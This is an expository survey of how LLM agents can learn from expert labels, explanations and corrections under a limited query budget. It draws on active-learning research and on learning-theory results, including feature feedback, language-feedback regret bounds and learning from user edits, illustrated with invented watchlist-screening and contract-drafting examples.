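# Asking Human Experts Under a Query Budget: Labels, Explanations and Corrections as Guidance for LLM Agents

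## A fixed number of questions and three kinds of answer

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, to carry out a task over several steps. It looks up records, runs other software and decides what to do next. The model's training text may lack much of what the task requires, such as a company's rules, the exceptions its staff make, and last month's changes to both. One remedy is to let the agent ask a human expert. Expert time is scarce, so the agent works under a query budget, a limit on how much it may ask. Researchers study which questions the agent should send, how much it learns from different kinds of reply, and how soon further questions stop helping.

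### One customer, three replies

In an invented example, a payment company checks each new customer against a watchlist of people under sanctions or suspected of fraud. An agent receives the customer's record and a watchlist record and must return "match" or "no match". The customer is Ana Lucía Torres Vega, a Peruvian born on 4 March 1981. The watchlist has an Ana Torres, also Peruvian and born in 1981, with no day or month given. The agent drafts "no match" because the surnames differ. Its confidence is low, so it sends the case to a compliance officer, who thinks the two records describe the same woman.

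The officer could reply with one word, "match". This is a label, a verdict given without a reason, either as a choice from a fixed list or as a score. The officer could also add that people from Spanish-speaking countries usually have two surnames and that list compilers often drop the second, so a missing second surname is no sign of a different person. This is an explanation, a reason or rule in words that shows why a verdict is right (many papers call it a rationale). Or the officer could replace "the surnames differ" in the agent's draft with "the first surname agrees; the list omits the second". This is a correction, the expert's replacement for something the agent produced, which may be a step, an action, a draft or a written rule.

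The next customer is Jorge Luis Paredes Soto, from Chile, and the list entry is for Jorge Paredes. An agent that received the label has one solved case for comparison, and that case fits many lessons: a missing surname may be harmless, a shared nationality may settle the matter, or a bare year of birth may be enough. Only more labelled cases could show which lesson is right. An agent that received the explanation has a rule that covers Paredes Soto directly. The correction gives more guidance than the label but less than the explanation. It shows the agent where its reasoning went wrong and what the step should have looked like, but the agent must still work out that what held for Torres holds for Paredes.

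An explanation can also mislead an agent that applies it too broadly. Suppose a third customer is João Pereira Lima, a Brazilian, and the list has a João Lima. Portuguese names are usually shortened to the last surname, so the first surname, Pereira, is left out. An agent that applied the officer's rule to Brazilian names would look for "João Pereira", fail to find him, and make the same mistake with every later Brazilian customer.

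The three kinds overlap. With only two possible verdicts, correcting "no match" can only produce "match", so correcting a verdict is the same as giving a label. Correcting a step gives the agent more information because it locates the error. Correcting a rule may give it even more. For example, if the agent's notes contained "all surnames must agree" and the officer changed this to "all surnames that appear in both records must agree", the correction would also be an explanation. Experts also mix the kinds freely. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, give a worked example in which a single reply about a Malaysian customer contains a verdict, a remark on how Malay names shorten, and a policy on incomplete birth dates. Classifying that reply as an explanation and comparing it with a label would mean comparing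 a label plus two rules with a label alone.

### The problem stated formally

He and colleagues wrote down the problem for ARIA, their watchlist-screening agent, in a form that fits many other tasks. Cases x₁, x₂, …, x_N arrive one after another, and each case xᵢ has a correct answer yᵢ*. When case i arrives, the agent is in a state Θᵢ, which stands for everything it has learned so far. Its decision procedure π turns the case and the state into a prediction:

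ŷᵢ = π(xᵢ; Θᵢ)

The agent then either lets the prediction stand or asks the expert. If it asks, it picks a query qᵢ from a set of allowed types (a request for a verdict, say, or for the relevant rule), pays a cost c(qᵢ) greater than zero, and receives a reply hᵢ. An update procedure f turns the old state into the next one:

Θᵢ₊₁ = f(Θᵢ, xᵢ, ŷᵢ, qᵢ, hᵢ)

The aim is to make total performance over the stream as high as possible without overspending:

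maximise Σ Eval(ŷᵢ, yᵢ*) subject to Σ c(qᵢ) ≤ B

Here Eval scores a prediction against the correct answer, B is the query budget, and the second sum runs over the cases on which the agent asks a question. The designer controls the decision procedure π, the update f and the policy for asking. Two agents can therefore ask the same officer the same questions and perform very differently because one makes better use of the replies.

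Because the objective is a sum over the whole stream, it helps to ask early rather than late, since the earlier the agent learns a rule, the more cases the rule can help with. But an agent that uses all its questions in the first week can't ask about regulations that change in the fourth.

An agent's score can rise without any learning if cases settled by the expert count as the agent's successes. Suppose an agent gets 70 percent of a stream of 1,000 cases right by itself. It sends 100 cases at random to a perfect expert and learns nothing from the replies. Its score rises to 73 percent if the expert's verdicts count (630 correct answers of its own plus 100 from the expert), but stays at 70 percent if only its own predictions count. An experiment meant to measure learning has to separate the expert's direct contribution from any improvement in the agent's own predictions.

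### Choosing what to ask: active learning

The problem of choosing which cases to send to a person is much older than LLM agents. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner picks the examples that a person will label. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the founding hypothesis that a learner that chooses its own data should perform better with less training. Settles illustrates this with 400 points drawn from two overlapping clusters. A simple classifier given labels for 30 randomly chosen points sorted 70 percent of the remaining points correctly. The same kind of classifier reached 90 percent when it used its 30 labels on points close to its own dividing line.

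Much of this work assumes a pool, in which the learner has a large collection of unlabelled cases, ranks them all and sends the most useful ones to the expert. In a stream, cases arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide on each as it arrives. The compliance agent faces a stream and does not know who will apply tomorrow, so it needs a threshold for when to ask, whereas a pool learner needs only a ranking. The goal also differs slightly, because mistakes made along the way count in a stream. In the pool version, as Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) define it in *From Selection to Generation*, the budget limits the number of labelled cases and only the resulting model is judged.

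The agent uses a selection rule (called an acquisition function or a query strategy in the literature) to rank cases and decide which to ask about. The simplest and most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases on which the agent is least confident. Lewis and Gale (1994) named it in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Their procedure first applies a rough classifier to every unlabelled text and selects the texts whose estimated probability of belonging to the category is closest to 0.5. A person labels those, the classifier trains again on everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeats for as long as the person is willing to continue.

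Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 newswire headlines and ten rare categories, such as stories about savings bonds. Random selection works poorly when a category is rare. If one text in a thousand belongs to the category and a person labels 500 at random, the sample will usually contain no members, and the classifier will have no positive examples to learn from. (Watchlist matches are similarly rare.) In most categories, random selection needed at least 100,000 labels to match uncertainty sampling with fewer than 1,000, and the largest reduction in labels was 500-fold. That figure should be treated with some caution because in six of the ten categories, the classifier trained on 999 chosen labels beat the one trained on every headline. As Lewis and Gale point out, this suggests that their training method made poor use of large samples. Lewis also published a corrigendum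 with additional data, listed in the contents of *Special Interest Group on Information Retrieval Forum* (1995).

"Least confident" has one obvious meaning when there are two verdicts, but several when there are more. Suppose the agent can choose "match", "no match" or "refer upward", and gives them probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 for one customer and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. If the agent asks about the customer whose top verdict has the lower probability, it picks the first, since 0.48 is less than 0.50. If it uses entropy, the sum of −p log p over all the verdicts, it picks the second, whose probabilities are spread more widely, giving an entropy of 1.04 against 0.83 (with natural logarithms).

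Both rules rely on the agent's own estimate of its confidence, and a single model can be confident and wrong. Selection by disagreement compares several models instead. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed the idea in 1992 under the name "query by committee". In the version that Lewis and Gale describe, the learner draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels it has so far, and asks for a label only where the two disagree. Later versions keep a standing committee and measure how evenly its votes split, so a three-to-two vote among five members is a stronger reason to ask than a four-to-one vote. Settles reports that committees of only two or three members have worked well in practice.

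Selecting cases by uncertainty or by disagreement tends to favor outliers. The case the agent is most uncertain about may be a garbled record unlike any other, and the officer's answer to it won't help with later cases. Settles describes one fix, which is to multiply a case's uncertainty by its average similarity to all the other cases, so that the agent favors uncertain cases that resemble many others.

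### What a question costs

The formal statement does not specify the cost c(q) of a query. He and colleagues let each type of query have its own cost but, for simplicity, suggest setting every cost to one in experiments. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) finds that most work also assumes the same cost for every example, and warns that selection rules tend to pick difficult and ambiguous cases, which may take a person longer. Counting questions can therefore make the methods that ask the hardest ones look more efficient than they are.

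*Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008) showed how much the unit of payment matters. The task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a program marks each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and a person fixes the errors. Haertel and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling, selection by committee, random choice and a crude rule that always picked the longest sentence. They kept the results fixed and changed only the unit of payment.

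| Annotators earn a fee per | Outcome |
|---|---|
| sentence | Uncertainty sampling slightly ahead of the committee; longest sentence does rather well |
| word | Committee ahead of uncertainty sampling; longest sentence worse than random |
| corrected tag | Random choice slightly ahead of all the others |

The same runs thus gave three different winners. To get closer to real effort, Haertel and colleagues used a formula from a timing study, which gives each sentence about 3.8 seconds per word, 5.4 seconds per correction and a fixed 12.6 seconds. A sentence of 20 words with two errors takes about 99 seconds, and one of 40 words with eight errors about 207, though each is one query. The formula is rough, explaining only about 18 percent of the variation in annotators' times. Measured in estimated hours, the best rule was a form of uncertainty sampling that divides the uncertainty score by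 sentence length. It reached 96.5 percent accuracy in 77 percent fewer hours than random choice.

Expert time in minutes is probably the best measure of the budget, according to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, especially when comparing tasks as different as labelling examples and writing rules. That comparison is close to the one between labels and explanations. But minutes are hard to budget in advance. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) reports that labelling times vary greatly between queries and between people, and generally fall with practice. With a simulated expert, meaning a language model or program that answers in place of a person, there are no human minutes to measure.

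Comparing labels and explanations by number of questions is more misleading when the expert spends less time reading each case. Suppose a compliance officer needs 5 seconds to give a verdict and another 60 to type a reason. If reading the case takes three minutes, an hour is enough for 19 labels or 14 explanations, and the comparison is only slightly unfair. If the agent's summary cuts the reading to 20 seconds, an hour allows 144 labels or 42 explanations. A study that allowed 42 questions of each kind would then give explanations more than three times as much of the officer's time. According to He and colleagues, their compliance experts take about 12 minutes to review a case from scratch and are much quicker when answering an agent's query, so the shorter reading time is the more realistic assumption for an agent that presents its case well.

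A third unit is money. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) give their system a fixed sum and a price for each pairing of question and expert. In their opening example, a question costs $7 for one specialist and $4 for another, so $100 buys 14 consultations with the first or 25 with the second. This lets the agent weigh whom to ask as well as what to ask. For their simulations, Wu and colleagues set each expert's rate in proportion to the cumulative impact factor of the expert's publications, so the price reflects academic standing rather than effort.

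Papers differ on what counts as one query. In *SynAct* (2026), a method for teaching agents from expert feedback, the budget B counts decision points in the agent's attempts at a task. With B set to 20, the expert is called once per round, reviews twenty decision points and writes one reusable rule based on them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies one penalty for interrupting the person and another for the time the answer takes. If the agent finds the information by itself and withdraws the question in time, only the interruption penalty applies. Converting either budget into a number of questions requires knowing what the expert did.

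### Once the learner could read

Lewis and Gale's classifier worked from the words in headlines and from yes-or-no labels, so it could not use a remark about Spanish surnames. Settles describes a 2006 method by Raghavan and colleagues that let people give a simple form of explanation that a classifier could use. It asked them about single words as well as whole documents, so a person could mark "puck" as a sign of hockey. People often found words much easier to judge than documents, and mixing the two kinds of question worked very well.

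A language model can use an expert's written explanation as it stands. Xia and colleagues include work that collects short rationales from annotators along with their labels. An LLM agent can also write clear questions. When Baum and Lang had a neural network generate handwritten characters for people to identify in 1992, many of the images were hybrids that no one could recognise, and Lewis and Gale expected that text generated by a learning algorithm would probably be unreadable too. An LLM agent can even ask about a rule without showing a case, such as "Does a missing second surname count against a match?" Older selection rules can't choose such a question because they only rank cases.

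One way for an agent to absorb the reply is to write it down, either in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it acts, or in a knowledge store, a collection of written rules and past cases that it consults later. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The officer's rule about surnames can then take effect with the next customer, and staff can read it or delete it if the policy changes. However, the rule helps only if the agent retrieves it for customers it applies to, such as Paredes Soto, and not for others, such as Pereira Lima. *SynAct* addresses this by applying a rule only when the current failure matches the error pattern that led to the rule.

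The other way is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's behaviour through its weights. Wu and colleagues fine-tune on the experts' answers using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The agent then doesn't need to look up the answers, and it may apply what it learned to cases that share no wording with the original. But fine-tuning requires a separate training run, one answer among many may have little effect, and nobody can remove a single rule when the regulator changes it.

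Whether the agent learns from feedback through fine-tuning or a knowledge store affects how the kinds of feedback compare. Labels are ready-made training examples, so several hundred of them suit fine-tuning well, but an agent can read only a few at a time from a knowledge store. A general rule is compact and immediately useful in a store, but it adds only one line of text to a training set unless someone turns it into examples. If an experiment finds explanations better than labels using one of these methods, the order might therefore change with the other.

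## Theory of what an answer can teach

An expert's reply can teach an agent only as much as it narrows down the rules the expert might be following, whether the reply ends up in a knowledge store or in the model's weights. Theorists therefore start with the set of possible rules and work out how many questions or mistakes it takes to find the right one. Their results hold for every case that meets the stated assumptions, which no experiment can establish, but real experts and agents may not meet those assumptions.

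### One deciding clause out of sixteen

In another invented example, an agent drafts contracts that may contain any of 16 optional clauses. The company's lawyer approves a draft if it contains one particular clause and rejects it otherwise. The agent knows that a single clause determines the verdict, but not which one. Each draft is a case with 16 yes-or-no features, one for each clause.

Suppose the lawyer gives only labels. The agent sends a draft with clauses 1 to 8. If the lawyer approves it, the deciding clause is one of those eight, and if not, it is one of the other eight. Each later draft contains half of the remaining candidates, so the agent finds the clause in four questions. No choice of drafts can guarantee fewer, because three yes-or-no replies can form only eight patterns and there are 16 possibilities. Choosing the drafts helps, because if each contained a random half or so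 of the clauses, the agent would have only an 89 percent chance of knowing the answer after seven labels.

An explanation such as "it needs clause 11" identifies the required clause with one question. It carries four bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The number of labels needed to find the clause grows slowly with the number of clauses. It would take ten labels for 1,000 clauses and 20 for a million, while one explanation would be enough in either case.

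The value of a correction depends on how much the lawyer changes. Suppose the agent sends a draft with no optional clauses. It knows that the lawyer will reject this draft, so a label would teach it nothing. If the lawyer adds only clause 11, the agent learns what the explanation would have taught it. If the lawyer adds four clauses, the agent still has four candidates and needs two more labels. If the lawyer substitutes the company's standard template, with all 16 clauses, the correction teaches the agent no more than the label would. A correction also teaches no more than a label when the draft is already acceptable and the lawyer returns it unchanged.

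One explanation replaces four labels when the budget is counted in questions. With the timings imagined earlier for a compliance officer (20 seconds to read a well-presented case, 5 to give a verdict and 60 to type a reason), four labels take 100 seconds and one explanation takes 85. Most of the explanation's advantage therefore disappears when the budget is counted in minutes, but it returns if there are 1,000 clauses to search.

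### Naming a feature that separates two cases

Few real tasks turn on a single feature. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, studied tasks with many rules, in which the teacher explains each error by naming one difference between two cases. Their example is a program that learns to classify animals. In each round:

1. A new animal arrives, such as a seahorse.
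2. The learner predicts a class and cites an animal it has already seen in that class: "mammal, because it is similar to a horse".
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher does not reply.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class, "fish", and a feature that the new animal has and the cited one lacks, "lives in water".

Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the cases fall into m groups, unknown to the learner, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. All members of a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some single feature separates them. They also assume that the teacher always names a feature that separates the groups of the two animals being compared, not just the two animals. This feature does not have to separate all fish from all mammals, which would be impossible here because whales live in water too.

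The learner keeps a list of rules, each tied to one remembered case. When a rule gives a wrong prediction, the learner narrows it by adding the opposite of the feature φ that the teacher named:

C[x̂] := C[x̂] ∧ ¬φ

Here x̂ is the remembered case and C[x̂] is the set of conditions that a new case must meet for the rule to apply. When no rule applies, the learner predicts a default class, and if that is wrong, it starts a new rule with the named feature as its only condition. Every mistake therefore adds exactly one condition. Each group produces at most one rule, and a rule has at most m conditions, because each condition after the first permanently excludes another group. The learner therefore makes at most m² mistakes, or 100 for ten groups, however many features there are. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is km. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*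 (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proves that every learner makes on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case, so no other algorithm can improve much on the m² limit.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran the algorithm on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features and seven classes. A program served as the teacher and chose at random among the features that separated the two animals. In the run they describe, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. They did not run a learner that received only labels for comparison.

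An anonymous NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the method seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. The objection is partly right, since every condition in the final list comes from the teacher, but comparing a seahorse with a horse is much easier than writing a complete set of rules for the animal kingdom. A more serious problem for an agent with a query budget is that the teacher has to check every prediction to find the wrong ones. The mistake bound limits only the number of explanations, so over 10,000 cases with 100 mistakes, the teacher writes 100 explanations but still reviews all 10,000 predictions.

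The m² bound covers the worst possible order of cases. In an ordinary stream, common groups will tend to cause mistakes before rare ones, so early explanations should help with more cases than later ones. The return on each additional query would then fall, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups. They define a teacher as any pair of functions, one that labels every case and one that names a feature for every pair of cases with different labels. For a given class of teachers, they find the largest number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best deterministic learner while still replying as some teacher in the class would. They call this number the DFF dimension.

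They use it to compare explanations with labels in an extreme version of the contract example, with infinitely many features, one of which decides the verdict. With explanations, the learner makes a single mistake. It predicts "no" every time, citing a case that has none of the features, until it is wrong. The teacher must then name a feature that the new case has, and this teacher only ever names the deciding one. With labels alone, an opponent can make the learner err in every round. After any number of labels, infinitely many features still fit, so the opponent can present a case that has infinitely many of them and lacks infinitely many others, then give whichever verdict the learner did not predict.

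However, Bar Oz and colleagues prove that any task with labels can be turned into one with useless explanations. The teacher names the feature "is this particular case", which is true of the new case and false of the cited one. Such an explanation is true but doesn't help with any other case, so the best possible number of mistakes is the same as with labels alone.

### Teachers who make errors

Dasgupta and Sabato allowed the teacher up to k exceptions, meaning cases such as the platypus that do not fit the groups. One could treat these as correct and add groups to accommodate them, but a single exception may then require as many extra groups as there are features. Their algorithm instead waits for confirmation. If at most s exceptions can produce the same misleading feature for a rule, it narrows the rule only after s + 1 replies have named that feature. The number of mistakes is at most

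(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

With ten groups, five exceptions and s = 1, this limit is 375. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) describes a simpler and better method that accepts each feature immediately and deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. A sound rule never gets that long, so the method deletes only rules that an exception has spoiled. The limit falls to m(m − 1) + mk, or 140 in the same example, and each exception adds at most ten mistakes.

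Without the assumption about groups, errors in the explanations can lead to more mistakes. Let d be the lowest possible number of mistakes with a perfect teacher. Bar Oz and colleagues give an algorithm that restarts whenever it has made d + 1 mistakes, because that many mistakes prove that an exception has occurred. It makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes, and for some classes of teachers no algorithm can do much better. When the replies are labels, the best bound is k + Θ(√(kd) + d), where Θ hides a constant factor. For d = 10 and k = 100, the limit is 1,110 mistakes with explanations and 100 plus a modest multiple of 42 with labels. In the worst case, each wrong explanation therefore adds about ten mistakes, compared with about one for each wrong label.

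This comparison understates the value of explanations. First, it uses the same d for both, although d is often much smaller with explanations. In the example above, it was one with explanations and infinite with labels alone. Second, the worst-case classes are contrived. An expert's remarks usually make some sense on their own, but Bar Oz and colleagues used secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, to build classes in which d explanations together reveal the rule and any d − 1 reveal nothing beyond the labels.

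### Feedback in any words

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, extended the theory from named features to any reply in words. At each step t, the agent takes an action Aₜ, such as submitting a draft, and receives feedback Oₜ. The action also earns a reward Rₜ between 0 and 1, which the agent does not see. Its regret is the reward it misses over T steps by not always taking the best action:

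Regret(T) = Σ (R*max − E[Rₜ])

A hypothesis η is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward r_η(a) of each action a and the feedback f_η(a) it would receive. An example is "The lawyer requires clause 11 and rejects everything else." The agent tests hypotheses with a verifier, which assigns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1. The loss is zero if η is consistent with receiving feedback o on action a.

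A verifier does not need the right answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent guesses heads and receives the feedback "match", the verifier rules out 0, because such a coin never lands heads, but leaves both 0.1 and 0.5 possible.

The theory rests on these assumptions:

- The set of actions is finite, and each action has a fixed reward. (Xu and colleagues note that the results extend to random rewards.)
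- The set of hypotheses, H, includes the true one.
- The agent can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis, though it need not know how a hypothesis produces feedback.
- The agent has access to a verifier.
- Feedback is unbiased. For every action a and hypothesis η, if η were true, no other hypothesis would have a lower average loss: η ∈ argmin E[ℓ(a, O, η′)], where the minimum is over all η′ in H and O is drawn from f_η(a).

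The last assumption tolerates individual misleading replies, provided that they don't favour a false hypothesis on average.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the feedback on all the earlier actions still leaves the reward of the next one in doubt. Formally, an action a is ε-transfer dependent on a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

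Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓmin(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε², with O drawn from f_η′(aᵢ),

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here ℓmin(aᵢ) is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis can reach on feedback generated by η′. In other words, if η fits the feedback from η′ almost as well as anything could, the two must nearly agree about the reward of a. Otherwise a is ε-transfer independent of the earlier actions. The dimension, written dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε), is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it.

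The main example is a hidden solution with L steps, where each step is one of |S| possibilities and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column of the table gives the order of magnitude for four steps with ten possibilities each.

| Reply | Dimension, up to a constant | L = 4, \|S\| = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|ᴸ | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 40 |
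| Position of the first wrong step and its replacement | L | 4 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

With only a verdict, the agent may have to try every combination. If it also learns where the first error is, it can solve one step at a time by trial and error. If it is given a replacement for the wrong step, it no longer needs trial and error. In a second example, the agent must guess a string of L zeros and ones. Marking each digit right or wrong reduces the dimension from 2ᴸ to 1, since one marked guess reveals the whole string.

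The table does not show that corrections teach more than explanations. Xu and colleagues call the position of the first wrong step an explanation, but it gives no reason for the verdict. A reason would also help little in their example, because the steps are unrelated and no rule connects them. The example has only one solution, so an expert who supplies it has finished the job, whereas a compliance officer who settles one customer's case has thousands more to come.

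A more general result concerns feedback that is at least as informative as the reward. Xu and colleagues call feedback discriminative if the verifier distinguishes any two hypotheses whose rewards differ. More exactly, the squared difference in reward must always be at most C times the extra verifier loss, for some constant C. They prove that, after rescaling the loss by C, the transfer eluder dimension is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, the corresponding measure for an agent that sees rewards directly. Adding an explanation to a verdict therefore can't increase this measure of difficulty, provided that the verifier still uses the verdict.

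The learning algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis whose average loss is close to the lowest. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. If not, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it. Its regret is at most of the order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √dim_TE

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The average regret per step thus shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving the guarantee takes 16 times as many steps. If the loss is a squared error, T^(3/4) improves to T^(1/2) and four times as many steps are enough. These are upper limits, and an actual agent may learn faster.

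A high dimension does not always mean a hard task. If the expert states the best action but says nothing about the rewards of the other actions, the dimension may be infinite, yet HELiX solves the task in one step. HELiX also receives free feedback at every step and has no query budget, so the theory describes what a reply can teach but not whether it is worth an expert's time.

In the practical version, a language model proposes hypotheses and scores each possible action under each hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Battleship and Minesweeper, where it earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting. Both methods received the same feedback from the game, so the experiment shows that deliberate exploration helps, but not which kinds of reply are most useful.

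### Corrections as replies to queries

Work on corrections began well before language models, in the study of how a program can learn a formal language, which is a set of valid strings. In the classic setting, called a membership query, the program submits a string and a teacher labels it valid or invalid. In a correction query, the teacher replaces an invalid string with a valid one.

*Learning Balls of Strings from Edit Corrections* (Becerra-Bonache, de la Higuera and colleagues, 2008) introduces the idea with a disk hidden in a plane. The learner picks a point outside the disk, and the teacher returns the nearest point inside it. The line through these two points must pass through the centre. A second outside point, in a different direction, gives another such line, and the centre is where the two lines cross. Yes-or-no answers about each point would narrow down the disk's position only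 gradually. Corrections teach more because the learner knows that the teacher always makes the smallest possible change. If the teacher could return any point in the disk, the lines might not pass through the centre.

A ball of strings is the set of all strings within a certain number of edits of a central string, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol. Becerra-Bonache and colleagues prove that no learner can efficiently identify these balls from membership queries, even if it can also make equivalence queries, in which it proposes a complete answer and the teacher accepts it or gives a counterexample. With correction queries, a learner can identify a subclass they call good balls, using a number of questions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

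The result is reversed for finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings. Membership and equivalence queries are enough to learn them efficiently, but correction queries are not. This may be partly because the correction learner has no equivalence queries here, so the comparison is not only between labels and corrections. Still, the nearest valid string is a much more informative reply for a ball, which is defined by distance, than for a language in which distance has no meaning. Becerra-Bonache and colleagues also note that even a polynomial number of questions may be too many for a person. Their algorithm performed well with a simulated human expert who gave approximate corrections.

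Another kind of correction makes automata easier to learn. *Learning DFA from Corrections*, by Becerra-Bonache, Bibire and Dediu, keeps the equivalence queries but lets the teacher answer each string with the first ending, in a fixed ordering of strings, that would make it valid. If the learner submits "ab" and receives "cde", it also knows the replies for "abc", "abcd" and "abcde" without asking. The estimated effect is to divide the number of queries by about the average length of a correction, which is useful but far smaller than the exponential gains in the examples of Xu and colleagues.

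### Three ways to read an edit

The teachers in these results return ideal corrections. People who edit an AI system's draft often fix only what bothers them most. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse what a model can learn from such edits through fine-tuning. Given a context x, the agent writes a response y and the user changes it to y′. A developer can use this record in three ways:

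- as a demonstration, by training the model to produce y′;
- as a preference, by training it to favour y′ over y;
- as a cost, by training it to write responses that need fewer edits.

Only the demonstration uses the edit as a full correction. The preference reduces it to a choice and the cost reduces it to a score, both of which are labels.

Misra and colleagues compare the three against an ideal policy π*, which keeps the expected amount of editing low without straying far from the original model. They assume that users edit towards this ideal, in the sense that

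q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

where q is the probability that the user changes one response into the other. They also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some chance γ of producing the ideal response straight away, and that the model is capable of representing both the ideal policy and the edited responses. The result for preferences needs a further assumption, that the recorded pairs cover the possible responses well enough to compare policies.

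Under these assumptions, demonstrations leave an error that more data can't remove. This error is at most proportional to (1 − γ) times the distance between the original model and the ideal, so it is small if users fix everything and can be large if they fix little. Preferences avoid this error, because a half-finished edit is still better than the draft, but they may need far more data where coverage is poor. Costs work best when a simple function predicts how much users will edit. In all three results, the number of edits needed to get within ε of the target grows as 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many edits, so the marginal return again falls steeply.

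Misra and colleagues tested demonstrations and preferences, but not costs, on summaries and emails. A language model with hidden style preferences played the user. "Strong" users edited for all of their preferences, and "weak" users edited for a random few. Each method trained on the same edits, 20,000 for summaries and 10,000 for emails, then wrote 200 responses for a strong user. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to response length, so lower is better.

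| Training method | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, demonstrations from weak users taught the model almost nothing about summaries. Preferences worked better than demonstrations with weak users, but on summaries from strong users they left the model worse than no training, which the theory does not predict. Combining the two in one run worked very well for summaries but poorly for emails from weak users. Every method in a column learns from the same edits, so the expert's effort is constant and the large differences within a column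 come entirely from how the learner uses the corrections.

### When more information teaches more

How much a reply teaches depends less on how many bits it contains than on how many wrong hypotheses it eliminates. The usual argument for explanations is that they teach more than labels because they carry more information, and the contract example seems to support this, with four bits for the explanation and one for the label. But a long remark about the wording of clause 3 also contains plenty of information, and it doesn't help the agent find clause 11.

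The agent's existing knowledge also limits what any reply can add. Suppose the agent has read many contracts and is 90 percent sure, with good reason, that clause 11 is the deciding one. It can send a draft with only that clause. Nine times out of ten a single label settles the question, and the average number of labels is at most 1.4. Explanations have the greatest advantage over labels where the agent knows least, as with a company's private rules.

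A relevant explanation helps only if it is also true. If the lawyer names clause 7 by mistake, an agent that trusts the reply will go on writing bad drafts. The agent can check the reply by sending a draft with only the named clause, which brings the total to two questions. If the lawyer rejects this draft, the agent still has 15 candidates and may need four more labels, making six questions. Assuming the verdicts are reliable, this approach takes fewer questions on average than the four needed with labels alone only if the lawyer names the right clause more than half the time. Most experts can easily meet that standard.

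The explanation must also state a rule that covers later cases. "Clause 11, because this supplier has gone bankrupt before" may be true but not help with the next supplier. The useless explanations that Bar Oz and colleagues constructed are an extreme example. In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, the teacher's features are useful because they separate whole groups of cases. If every case were its own group, the bound of m² mistakes would be worthless.

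Finally, the theory mostly assumes that the learner applies the rule correctly. A learner in the animal example can look up whether a seahorse lives in water, but a language model has to judge whether a loosely worded paragraph amounts to clause 11. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the agent misjudges an action's reward by up to δ, the limit on regret over T steps rises by 2δT. An error of 0.01 may therefore lose the agent 20 units of reward over 1,000 steps, and the loss per step never shrinks. An error in the verifier has a similar lasting effect. More explanations will not fix errors in how the agent interprets them, and in later experiments with simulated experts, agents failed to use explanations they had received.

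## Theory of when a question is worth its cost

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which an answer reduces the agent's expected loss. An answer can teach the agent a great deal and still cost more to obtain than it saves.

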